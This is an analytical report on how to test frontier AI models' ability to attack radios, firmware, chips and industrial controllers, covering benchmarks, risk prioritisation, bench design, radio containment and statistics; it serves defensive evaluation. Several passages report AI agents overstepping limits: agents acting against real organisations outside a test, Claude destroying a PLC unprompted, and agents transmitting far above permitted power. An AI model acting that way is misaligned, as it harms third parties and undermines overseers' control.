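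One of those trends is the score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix reported problems in real software projects. In early 2025, researchers forecast that the top score would rise from about 60% to 87% in a year. The leading models reached about 80%, and Claude Mythos Preview later scored 93%. AI agents also found a single flaw in a popular database program in 2024 and about 20 previously unknown flaws in open-source projects in 2025. Meserole was discussing software, but if general-purpose models get better at security because they are getting better at almost everything, their radio and firmware skills should improve too.

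However, any two abilities that improve with each generation of models will look closely linked over several years. Comparing models available at the same time is a fairer test, and the radio bench in *LoopHIL* gives some support to the argument. Without the framework, the two frontier models that Shah and colleagues tested completed seven of their eight runs, the two mid-sized models completed five and the two small ones completed one. GPT-5.5, which is strong at software attacks, was also far ahead of the other models on PLCBench.

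AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes a more direct comparison, in which the same seven models attempted a 32-step attack on a company network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. But the models came out over 18 months, so general improvement over that period could explain much of any agreement between the two sets of scores.

Irregular accepts that coding ability and cyber ability are probably highly correlated, but its *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* leaves general coding out of its list of skills to test, for three reasons. First, if the list included skills that underlie cyber ability, there would be no obvious place to stop, since English proficiency also helps with coding. Second, cyber tasks already require coding, so they test it indirectly. Third, the industry already gives coding enough attention.

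These reasons explain why a separate coding test would add little to a cyber evaluation, and they don't contradict the correlation. Irregular doesn't apply them to radio or hardware, but two of them would support separate tests there. An attack on a simulated company network doesn't indirectly test whether a model can produce a signal that a receiver accepts, and few evaluators test that separately.

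Irregular also distinguishes a capability, such as finding flaws, from the domain in which someone uses it. It notes that finding flaws in a website from the outside differs greatly from finding them in a known program on a workstation. A high score in one domain therefore leaves some doubt about the others, which in Irregular's examples include industrial equipment and mobile devices.

### From a ranking to a success rate

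Even if software scores ranked ten models correctly by hardware ability, the ranking wouldn't show whether the best model completes 5% or 80% of attacks on a device, and a risk assessment depends on that difference.

Tools alone can make a large difference. In RadioBench, Lei and colleagues raised a model's success rate from 1% to 79% by giving it special tools, although it already scored 87% on written questions without them. GPT-6 Astra failed the hardest *LoopHIL* task without the framework and completed it with the framework, in one run each. A model's software score is the same with or without these tools, so evaluators can't use it to predict the result unless they also know what tools an attacker would have.

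AI companies already use coding scores as evidence about security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) includes SWE-bench Verified in a table of cyber benchmarks and lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as citing it. *Closed-loop evaluation of LLM agents for embedded software development* argues that benchmarks of this kind capture the repeated work of fixing software but miss an essential part of embedded work, because whether firmware is correct depends on how the device behaves while it runs.

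Software scores also stop being useful predictors as they approach their maximum. Meserole said that many public cyber benchmarks are close to that point, and Claude Mythos Preview has completed every task in Cybench. If two later models do the same, Cybench can't distinguish them, even if one is much better at attacking firmware.

Evaluators could test several models on both software and hardware and work out how the scores relate. They would then need fewer hardware tests, though they would have to repeat some of them when better tools appeared. Nobody seems to have published this kind of calibration for radio, firmware or chips. Irregular has a related method, which predicts a device challenge's difficulty from a software score, but the company hasn't published the numbers needed to check it. For now, software scores can reasonably be used to identify models that are probably too weak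 to matter, but they are a poor estimate of what a strong model can do with a device.

### Where harm is likeliest

Even if a model has hardware skills, attackers may seldom use them. Someone at a desk can attack thousands of web servers in a day, but an attack over a short-range radio link usually requires a transmitter near each target, and opening a device takes equipment and time. Evaluators with limited budgets might therefore do more good by testing the attacks that criminals are most likely to attempt.

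In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (February 2025), Lukošiūtė and Swanda made the general case for setting priorities this way. They argued that risk depends on whether a model has a capability, how often attackers use it and how much harm results. Attackers are more likely to adopt a technique if it cuts costs, reaches more victims, needs little expertise or helps them avoid detection. The harm depends on who the attackers are, whether the technique is new and whether it lets more people attack.

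As a warning, Lukošiūtė and Swanda described a decade of research on adversarial examples, which are inputs subtly altered to fool a machine-learning model. One early paper had more than 18,000 citations, but they noted a striking absence of documented cases in which attackers had used mathematically optimised examples to cause harm in a working system. Radio and hardware tests could likewise produce impressive demonstrations of attacks that nobody carries out.

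Lukošiūtė and Swanda applied their method to chat assistants. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with at least 90% of 100 requests for help with common attack techniques, and answered between 33% and 55% correctly. The researchers judged the risk moderate, partly because this help would not let complete beginners carry out whole attacks. Within about a year, Claude Code could solve all the challenges in the RAND trial from simple instructions. An assessment of likely harm can therefore go out of date as quickly as a capability score.

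Lukošiūtė and Swanda discussed a similar objection, that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become threatening, so broad testing may give early warning of a risk that seemed unlikely. They replied that limited resources still force researchers to choose. That is true, but it justifies putting fewer resources into unlikely attacks, not leaving them out. They also named industrial control systems and company networks as valuable targets that deserve more research.

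### How developers set their priorities

Google DeepMind used a detailed version of this approach in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025). The researchers began with more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, combined these with incident records, and chose seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and attacks on previously unknown flaws. They chose them based on how common each type is, how much harm it does and how much AI is likely to help.

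They then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time, effort or expertise, and chose tests for them. They reasoned that AI is most dangerous when it makes one of these demanding stages easy. They compared the method to measuring inflation, with a regularly updated "basket" of attacks in place of household goods.

Some of the incidents Rodriguez and colleagues gave as examples involve devices, including KRACK (a weakness in Wi-Fi security), a flaw in Netgear equipment, and Stuxnet (malware that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges through their industrial controllers). But the 50 tests were private capture-the-flag challenges from Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, that covered exploiting flaws, avoiding detection and moving through simulated networks. Rodriguez and colleagues describe no radio equipment or physical controllers in them.

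So the search for likely and serious attacks did find some involving devices, but they dropped out when the team chose from an existing library of software tests. The framework is therefore weak evidence that device tests deserve low priority. Its reliance on past attempts to use AI also favours what attackers have already tried, much as Irregular's reliance on past incidents does.

The Frontier Model Forum's report, published in February 2026, recommends that developers start from the most severe outcomes and then find the bottlenecks where AI help would matter most. Its first example of a severe outcome is a destructive attack on critical infrastructure. The six areas of testing it lists are reconnaissance, social engineering, malicious code, finding and exploiting flaws, using security tools, and network operations. These areas are broad enough to include devices, but nothing in the list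 would prompt a developer to test them. None of the nine benchmarks in the report's table tests radio, firmware or chip design.

Formal risk models could in principle show where more testing is worthwhile. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine models that divide attacks into steps and estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, their success rate and the harm they do. Human experts and language models simulating experts based these estimates on Cybench and BountyBench scores.

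Krys, who works on such models, acknowledged that some experts considered a benchmark task irrelevant to the attack step they had to estimate. The team is working to add other evidence, including cyber ranges and incident records. Until it does, using these models to decide that hardware tests are unnecessary would be circular, because the models' estimates of danger are based on software scores.

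### Devices that attackers can reach remotely

Many attacks on devices don't require anyone to be nearby. The attackers who disrupted US water utilities in 2026 reached the controllers over the internet. Meserole warned that small operators in sectors such as water and energy may not have been worth a skilled attacker's effort, but that this will probably change as AI automates more of the work.

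Irregular's *Offense at Scale* similarly argues that harm grows when AI makes the hardest parts of an attack cheap enough to carry out against many targets instead of only selected ones. For a device, the hardest part may be working out how it behaves, as it was for Forescout and Dixken. A model that speeds up only that part could still increase the number of attacks.

The argument about scale is also incomplete because studying a device is different from attacking it. Someone may need one thermostat on a workbench to find a flaw, but if the flaw is reachable online, they can then attack every thermostat of that model remotely. The table applies this distinction to several kinds of attack. Its classifications are inferred from how the devices work, not measured.

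| Kind of attack | Must the attacker be near each target? | Does one discovery apply to many devices? |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in a router's network software | No, if the service is reachable online | Yes, wherever the same software runs |
| Attack on an internet-connected PLC | No | Partly, because plants run different processes |
| Flaw in a chip's logic | It depends on how the attacker can reach the flaw | Yes, in every unit with that design |
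| Attack over a short-range radio link | Yes | Often, but each attack needs a transmitter in range |
| Physical side-channel or fault-injection attack | Usually | Partly, because the attacker may have to repeat the work |

The case for giving hardware low priority is therefore strongest for the last two rows. Even there, a few attacks on important targets, such as the military systems that DOT&E tests, could do great harm.

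The groups most able to carry out those attacks are highly skilled and well resourced, but the Frontier Model Forum found that companies' safety frameworks generally don't set thresholds for such groups. The frameworks concentrate on the help a model could give people with little skill. A state agency can already put equipment near a target, so it would need the model mainly for expertise and speed.

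### When a model already has the top rating

A different objection to further tests applies to OpenAI's strongest models. The company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, has a cybersecurity level called Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" (attacks on flaws that defenders don't yet know about) for a wide range of well-defended, important systems without human help. The second is that, when someone gives it only a broad goal, it can work out a new way to attack a well-defended target and carry out the whole attack.

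On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet new security requirements, began monitoring all of the model's agentic work for risky actions, and planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold. Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions and an accompanying *Safety overview* (2026).

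All the evidence OpenAI described was about software. Besides the perfect ExploitBench score, it included an internal test on 20 recent, serious flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws during that test. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protections and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

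The objection is correct for this rating. Meeting one condition is enough for a Critical rating, so a poor result with a radio or PLC would not cancel the browser evidence. A good result could not raise the rating either, because Critical is the top level. Anyone who wants OpenAI to run radio and hardware tests on a model like Astra has to show that the tests would affect some other decision.

### Decisions that could still change

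OpenAI hasn't said which of its other decisions could depend on device tests. The claim that some could is an inference from published policies and results, and no evaluator has yet shown it in practice.

One such decision is how to design safeguards. Developers often use classifiers to screen requests and answers for signs of misuse. The Frontier Model Forum notes that recognising malicious intent can require knowing who is asking, what the target is and whether the help would remove a serious obstacle to an attack. Malicious intent is especially hard to recognise in requests about devices, because someone who asks for help changing a thermostat's firmware may be its manufacturer, its owner or an intruder.

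If a developer trains a classifier mainly on attacks on websites and networks, it may miss harmful firmware requests. If the developer blocks firmware work in general, many engineers will lose a useful tool. Testing how much the model adds to an attacker's abilities would help the developer decide whether blocking is worth that loss. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's announcement did not include a separate rate for devices, so the improvement may not apply equally to them.

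Device tests could also affect who receives a warning. When Astra found the two unknown flaws in V8, OpenAI began reporting them to V8's maintainers. Evidence that a model can attack water-plant controllers would concern utilities and equipment makers, who may need months to replace or isolate vulnerable equipment. Chip makers may need a warning before they manufacture a design. None of these groups can tell from a general announcement that a model has reached Critical whether their own products are at risk.

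The same evidence could influence who gets early access for defence. OpenAI initially limited Astra's advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and planned to expand access through its Daybreak Blue programme. If device tests showed a serious threat to industrial controllers, that would be a reason to include the controllers' manufacturers in the first group.

The strongest reason for more tests is to assess weaker models, since Astra's Critical rating doesn't apply to them. Many companies' policies have intermediate levels that require their own safeguards. Microsoft's High level, for example, covers meaningful help for people of low to medium skill in carrying out highly disruptive or destructive attacks, including on critical infrastructure. A model with mediocre software scores might reach that level because it can attack controllers. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers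 to base such ratings on several kinds of evidence, so a PLC test would be one part of that evidence.

Good tools can also narrow the gap between models, as they did in RadioBench, where four models had nearly equal success rates inside the same system. A model that trails Astra on software may therefore trail it by less on some device tasks.

This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. AISI describes the time before these models catch up with the strongest closed ones as a period for defenders to prepare. Meserole warned that developers can copy a stronger model's abilities without its safeguards by training on its outputs. If a test reveals a dangerous ability in a closed model after release, the company can still restrict access or add safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model needs the result before release, because nobody can recall downloaded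 copies.

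## What fuller coverage would require

Published projects already offer workable solutions to most design problems in radio and hardware testing, though no single project combines them all. It is harder to pay for enough equipment and runs to support firm conclusions.

### Choosing tasks from a threat catalogue

Checking tests against a public catalogue of threats would reveal gaps, such as the device attacks missing from Google DeepMind's tests. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains one catalogue for embedded devices and another that includes industrial systems.

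MITRE's *EMB3D™ Threats Enumeration* lists 81 threats to embedded devices. A user lists a device's properties, looks up the threats MITRE links to each one, and judges whether the device is vulnerable. For example, the property "includes a microprocessor" is linked to three side-channel threats and one fault-injection threat. A thermostat that accepts updates over the internet faces another threat, because a remotely started update can disable it. An evaluator could use the list to check, for each threat, whether any test shows that an AI agent can carry it out.

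The other catalogue, ATT&CK, has a section for industrial control systems (ICS). It sorts attackers' behaviour into tactics (their goals) and techniques (ways of reaching them). According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October version for ICS has 12 tactics and 78 techniques, and the same release added attacks on US water utilities. PLCBench is a precedent for using ATT&CK in AI evaluations, since its six stages broadly follow the ATT&CK progression from discovery to impact.

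The table shows which categories have any public test of a language model. It compares the category names in EMB3D and MITRE's ICS matrix with the published test descriptions, so the matches are approximate.

| Catalogue | Category | Any public test? |
|---|---|---|
| EMB3D | Hardware (16 threats) | Indirect: written questions in CESBench, and Mjolnir's checks for missing protections in code |
| EMB3D | System software (26) | Yes, including Mjolnir's scans of roots of trust |
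| EMB3D | Application software (30) | Yes, including FirmHive and VEXAIoT |
| EMB3D | Networking (9) | Yes, including the study of 5G phones |
| ATT&CK for ICS | Initial access | No, because the tests start after the attacker has some access |
| ATT&CK for ICS | Discovery, lateral movement, collection | Yes, in PLCBench and Cooling Tower |
| ATT&CK for ICS | Execution, persistence, privilege escalation, evasion, command and control | No separate scores, though Cooling Tower may require some of these |
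| ATT&CK for ICS | Inhibit response function | No separate score |
| ATT&CK for ICS | Impair process control, impact | Yes, in PLCBench |

A "yes" requires only one test of one threat. The gap at "inhibit response function", the tactic of stopping alarms and protective systems from working, may be the most serious for safety. PLCBench's agents had to work against protective rules, but Zhou and colleagues scored only what happened to the simulated process, so their results don't show how often an agent disabled a protection.

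EMB3D also has no separate category for radio. An evaluator could test all nine networking threats over a cable and consider the category finished. The checklist therefore needs an extra column for how the attacker reaches the device. It also needs some weighting, since an unweighted list counts a rare laboratory attack the same as a default password.

Even a hardware test may not measure the skills an attacker needs. *HWE-Bench* (2026) contains 417 tasks based on real repairs to chip designs, and the best agent completed 70.7% of them. That is good evidence of engineering ability, but repairing a bug doesn't require showing that an attacker could use it. The best agent completed more than 90% of the tasks on some smaller processor cores but less than 65% on complex complete systems, so a suite of small designs would have made it look more capable. Models' scores also differed more than they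 commonly do on software benchmarks, which is another reason not to infer chip skills from software scores.

### Choosing how realistic to be

An evaluator can imitate a device in software, connect a real device to simulated surroundings, or buy the finished product and test that.

| Level of realism | Cost | Repeatability | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation | Low, since ordinary computers can run many copies | High, since every run can start from an identical state | Electrical noise, exact timing, and unfamiliar ways of communicating with a device |
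| Hardware-in-the-loop | Moderate, since each device handles one run at a time | Good, if evaluators reset and check the device | Damage to equipment, operators' reactions, and any physics left out of the simulation |
| Off-the-shelf devices | High, since evaluators need racks of devices, spares and expert review | Lower, since updates and newly published flaws change the difficulty | The reason for a failure, since the chosen attack may be impossible |

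Emulation suits early tests because a mistake has almost no consequences. *Closed-loop evaluation of LLM agents for embedded software development* presents its emulated board as a safe, repeatable stage before work on hardware. Evaluators have a similar option for industrial controllers. Alsabbagh's *Investigating the Security of OpenPLC* describes open-source controller software that runs on almost any computer or on cheap boards. Its makers intended it as an affordable substitute for expensive PLCs.

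PLCBench's software controller did not reveal the communication problems that agents had with two of the real PLCs, but it was just as informative about what happened once agents had established communication. Evaluators could therefore use software controllers, which are cheap to run, to study how agents manipulate a process, and reserve real controllers for testing whether agents can communicate with them.

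Large studies are possible on real controllers. The 240 runs on PLCs took 118 hours of controller time, or about half an hour each. One PLC running continuously would have needed about five days. Four PLCs sharing the work evenly could finish in about 30 hours, not counting preparation and resets.

Off-the-shelf devices are the only level that includes everything the manufacturer shipped, and Irregular's FrontierCyber shows that evaluators can run them in racks and return them to a known state. They make the most sense as a final check on a few important products. When an agent fails on one, earlier results from emulation can help show whether it lacked a basic skill or ran into a defence the emulator didn't include.

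### Running the bench

A device keeps the changes an agent makes to it, so it has to be reset between runs. In PLCBench, software locks the PLC so that no other run can use it, restores its stored values and the simulated process, and reads the values back. If they are wrong, the run doesn't start. After the run, the software saves the evidence before it restores anything, so that the clean-up can't erase it. Zhou and colleagues repeated runs that failed because of faulty equipment, since those failures aren't evidence about the agent's ability.

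The team also repeats its proof that each task is possible whenever it changes the control program, the simulated process or anything else that could affect the result. This is tedious, but broken tasks can do more than lower a score. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes agents that acted against real people and organisations outside a cyber test, using internet access that AISI had allowed. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the permitted scope. AISI is now adding checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route, and monitoring that can block actions during a test. It will also require a reason for granting internet access. Evaluators using a hardware bench would have to apply the same limits to the devices, since a phone with a working SIM card also connects to the outside world.

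Shah and colleagues gave agents ready-made measurements and also let them run their own analysis scripts on the saved recordings. Those scripts had no access to the network or any device, so a capable agent could look beyond the standard measurements without bypassing the bench's controls.

Grading needs a separate copy of the evidence. For each *LoopHIL* run, an independent program decoded the agent's recording again and confirmed that the radio had made it. In the hardest task, the program also compared the agent's log of received packets with the receiver's own output. The framework kept a digital fingerprint of every firmware file it installed, so the team could later check which code was on the device. PLCBench goes further by scoring each run from its archive with fixed rules, so anyone can repeat the scoring and get the same result without a human or AI judge.

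Evaluators also need spare devices. Claude permanently disabled Forescout's PLC although nobody had told it to break anything, according to Security Affairs' *$536 and 8 Hours*. One such accident ends a study that has only one device. Evaluators also have to confirm that the spares have the same hardware revision and firmware as the original, or they may mistake a difference between devices for a difference between AI models.

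### Keeping radio tests legal and contained

Governments divide the radio spectrum into bands and set rules for who may transmit in each. Many bands require a licence, while others are open to unlicensed devices that stay within limits on power and sometimes on transmission time. Shah and colleagues used two of these open bands under the rules of Singapore's regulator and Part 15 of the US Federal Communications Commission's rules. Part 15 devices must not cause harmful interference to other users and must accept the interference they receive. The open bands differ between countries, so a test that is legal in one country may be illegal in another.

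Mobile networks and aircraft mostly use bands that are not open in this way. A laboratory testing devices in those bands will usually need permission or a way to contain the signals. A shielded enclosure, a metal box or room, greatly weakens any signal that passes through its walls. Doors and cables can leak, so evaluators have to measure what escapes. They can also replace the antennas with cables and attenuators, components that weaken the signal to a safe level. Whether either precaution removes the need for a licence depends on local law.

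Containment also makes the test less realistic. A cable removes most of the echoes and interference of a real radio link, so the task may be easier for an agent than it would be over the air. *LoopHIL* avoided this problem by testing over the air within the ordinary limits, but that approach rules out devices that use licensed bands.

Asking the agent to respect the limits is not enough. On the simplest *LoopHIL* task, agents working without the framework transmitted at up to 19 decibels above the requested level, about 80 times the power. When the team's software checked each command before it reached the transmitter, every run used the requested power. Those checks rely partly on what the agent's firmware declares about its own transmissions, so a wrong declaration could in principle get past them. A separate receiver that monitors the actual signal and can switch off the transmitter would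 provide protection that doesn't depend on the agent's code.

### How many runs a claim needs

Hardware studies tend to have few runs, and the usual formula for a margin of error works badly with small numbers. If five of six attempts succeed, it gives a range from 54% to 113%, which is impossible. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends alternatives that include the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

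Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. A method for 95% intervals should capture the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for pass-or-fail tests, after comparing several methods on simulated and real data.

On the hardest *LoopHIL* task, five of six runs with the framework succeeded, which is the published 83%. The 95% Wilson interval runs from about 44% to 97%, so the result is compatible with a method that fails more often than it works.

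That range describes models like these as a group, because the six runs came from six different models. The range for any one model is even wider. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in its only run, which gives an interval from 21% to 100%.

The improvement from 17% to 83% on the same task is also less certain than it looks. Four models went from failure to success and none went the other way. If the framework made no difference and each change was equally likely to go in either direction, all four changes would still go in the same direction one time in eight. The evidence is stronger across all four tasks, where all six changes were improvements. Under the same assumptions, six changes would all go in the same direction about 3% of the time.

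Failures need the same care. Suppose an agent fails all ten of its attempts to attack a thermostat. The highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is about 26% for ten runs. An agent that really succeeded 26% of the time would fail ten times in a row in about one experiment out of 20. So "the model cannot do this" is too strong a conclusion from ten failures. The evidence supports "the model probably succeeds less than about a quarter of the time in this set-up".

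A low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. At 10% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is 88%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, an evaluator needs 59 independent attempts without a success. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299. At half an hour per run on a single PLC, 59 runs take about 30 hours and 299 take about six days. The actual times would probably be longer, because agents often use all their allotted time when they fail.

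These bounds also assume that the runs are independent and that the agent, tools and target stay the same. Fifty-nine failures on one thermostat could mean that this type of thermostat has no suitable flaw, and would reveal little about other thermostats. A bound also does not apply to the next version of the AI model. AISI found that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the Cooling Tower range, which an earlier version had failed.

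Confidence intervals need a different calculation when runs are grouped. In PLCBench, Kimi K2.7 succeeded in nine of 48 runs, but all nine successes came from four of the 16 pairings of PLC and process. The Wilson interval would be 10% to 32% if every run were independent. Zhou and colleagues kept the runs from each pairing together and got a wider interval, from 4% to 38%. An evaluator with a fixed budget therefore usually learns more from testing a new device than from more runs on the same one.

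### What to publish

Evaluators should report results separately for radio, firmware, chips, whole devices and controllers, because a single total can hide a complete failure, or a dangerous success, in any of them. They should also state what the tests left out. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, says that its 50 capture-the-flag challenges don't test persistence, large-scale discovery of new flaws or operations against hardened real systems, and that a stronger scaffold would probably raise the scores. A developer could make a similar statement about devices in one sentence.

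Readers also need to know how hard the evaluators tried. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) compared models on Cybench at fixed costs. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% of the tasks with a limit of $0.80 per attempt and 86.4% with a limit of $2.10. Each figure describes what someone could get for that price, so neither is the correct score on its own. AISI likewise published the number of runs and the token limit for each model on The Last Ones, so readers can see where the evidence is limited.

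Results tables need to report refusals separately. In the same Cybench comparison, scores alone would have ranked two of the strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at the bottom. Claude Fable 5 scored 0% because it refused all 117 attempts before using a single tool. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4%, but Kassianik and colleagues classified 106 of its 117 attempts as refusals, and the other 11 all succeeded.

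The date belongs beside the score, together with the versions of the model and the device, as in Irregular's dated snapshots.

Some details should stay private. PLCBench's planned release includes the scoring rules, process models, cleaned-up prompts, the outcome of every run and a version that needs no PLC. It leaves out working attack scripts, exact sequences of successful commands and complete records of attacks on particular controllers. This lets others check the calculations without getting a ready-made attack. Evaluators who find a new flaw in a product should tell the manufacturer first, as happens with FrontierCyber.

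Because of this secrecy, outsiders can't confirm that a claimed attack worked. A government institute or another trusted laboratory could examine the full records and publish its conclusions.

### Who could build it

Several organisations already have part of what is needed. Irregular has the racks of phones and routers, and Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that the company also works with governments. The UK's AI Security Institute has early access to models and experience with an industrial range. University teams built the radio bench and PLCBench, but they normally have to wait until a model is public and use it with its safeguards on.

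US national laboratories have the strongest facilities for industrial equipment. Lawrence Livermore launched the Mjölnir AI Testbed with CESER, and its extension, Stormbreaker, can also evaluate attacks by AI. *NLR's Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* describes research at the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) on how attackers could use AI against energy systems, including at the firmware level. NLR's ARIES Cyber Range combines simulation and emulation of networks and power equipment. NLR has the equipment and specialists for a dangerous capability evaluation, but its page gives no scores for particular models.

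Nobody appears to have published the full cost of such a programme. Model use is a small part of it. A run on the *LoopHIL* bench cost about $0.98 with a frontier model, so 59 runs would cost less than $60. The bench consists of commercial radios, development boards and measuring instruments, which probably cost thousands of dollars rather than hundreds of thousands. Industrial controllers and racks of phones would add to that.

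Skilled labour is likely to be the largest expense. Irregular had been building FrontierCyber for six months when it announced the suite. Some of the work in building such tests carries over from one device to the next. Shah and colleagues moved their framework to another microcontroller and another radio by writing a profile and a driver for each. They did not change the agent or the tasks, and they saw similar trends. A shared bench with replaceable parts would spread the initial cost over many tests, but someone would still have to update and repair the devices and write new tasks as models improve.
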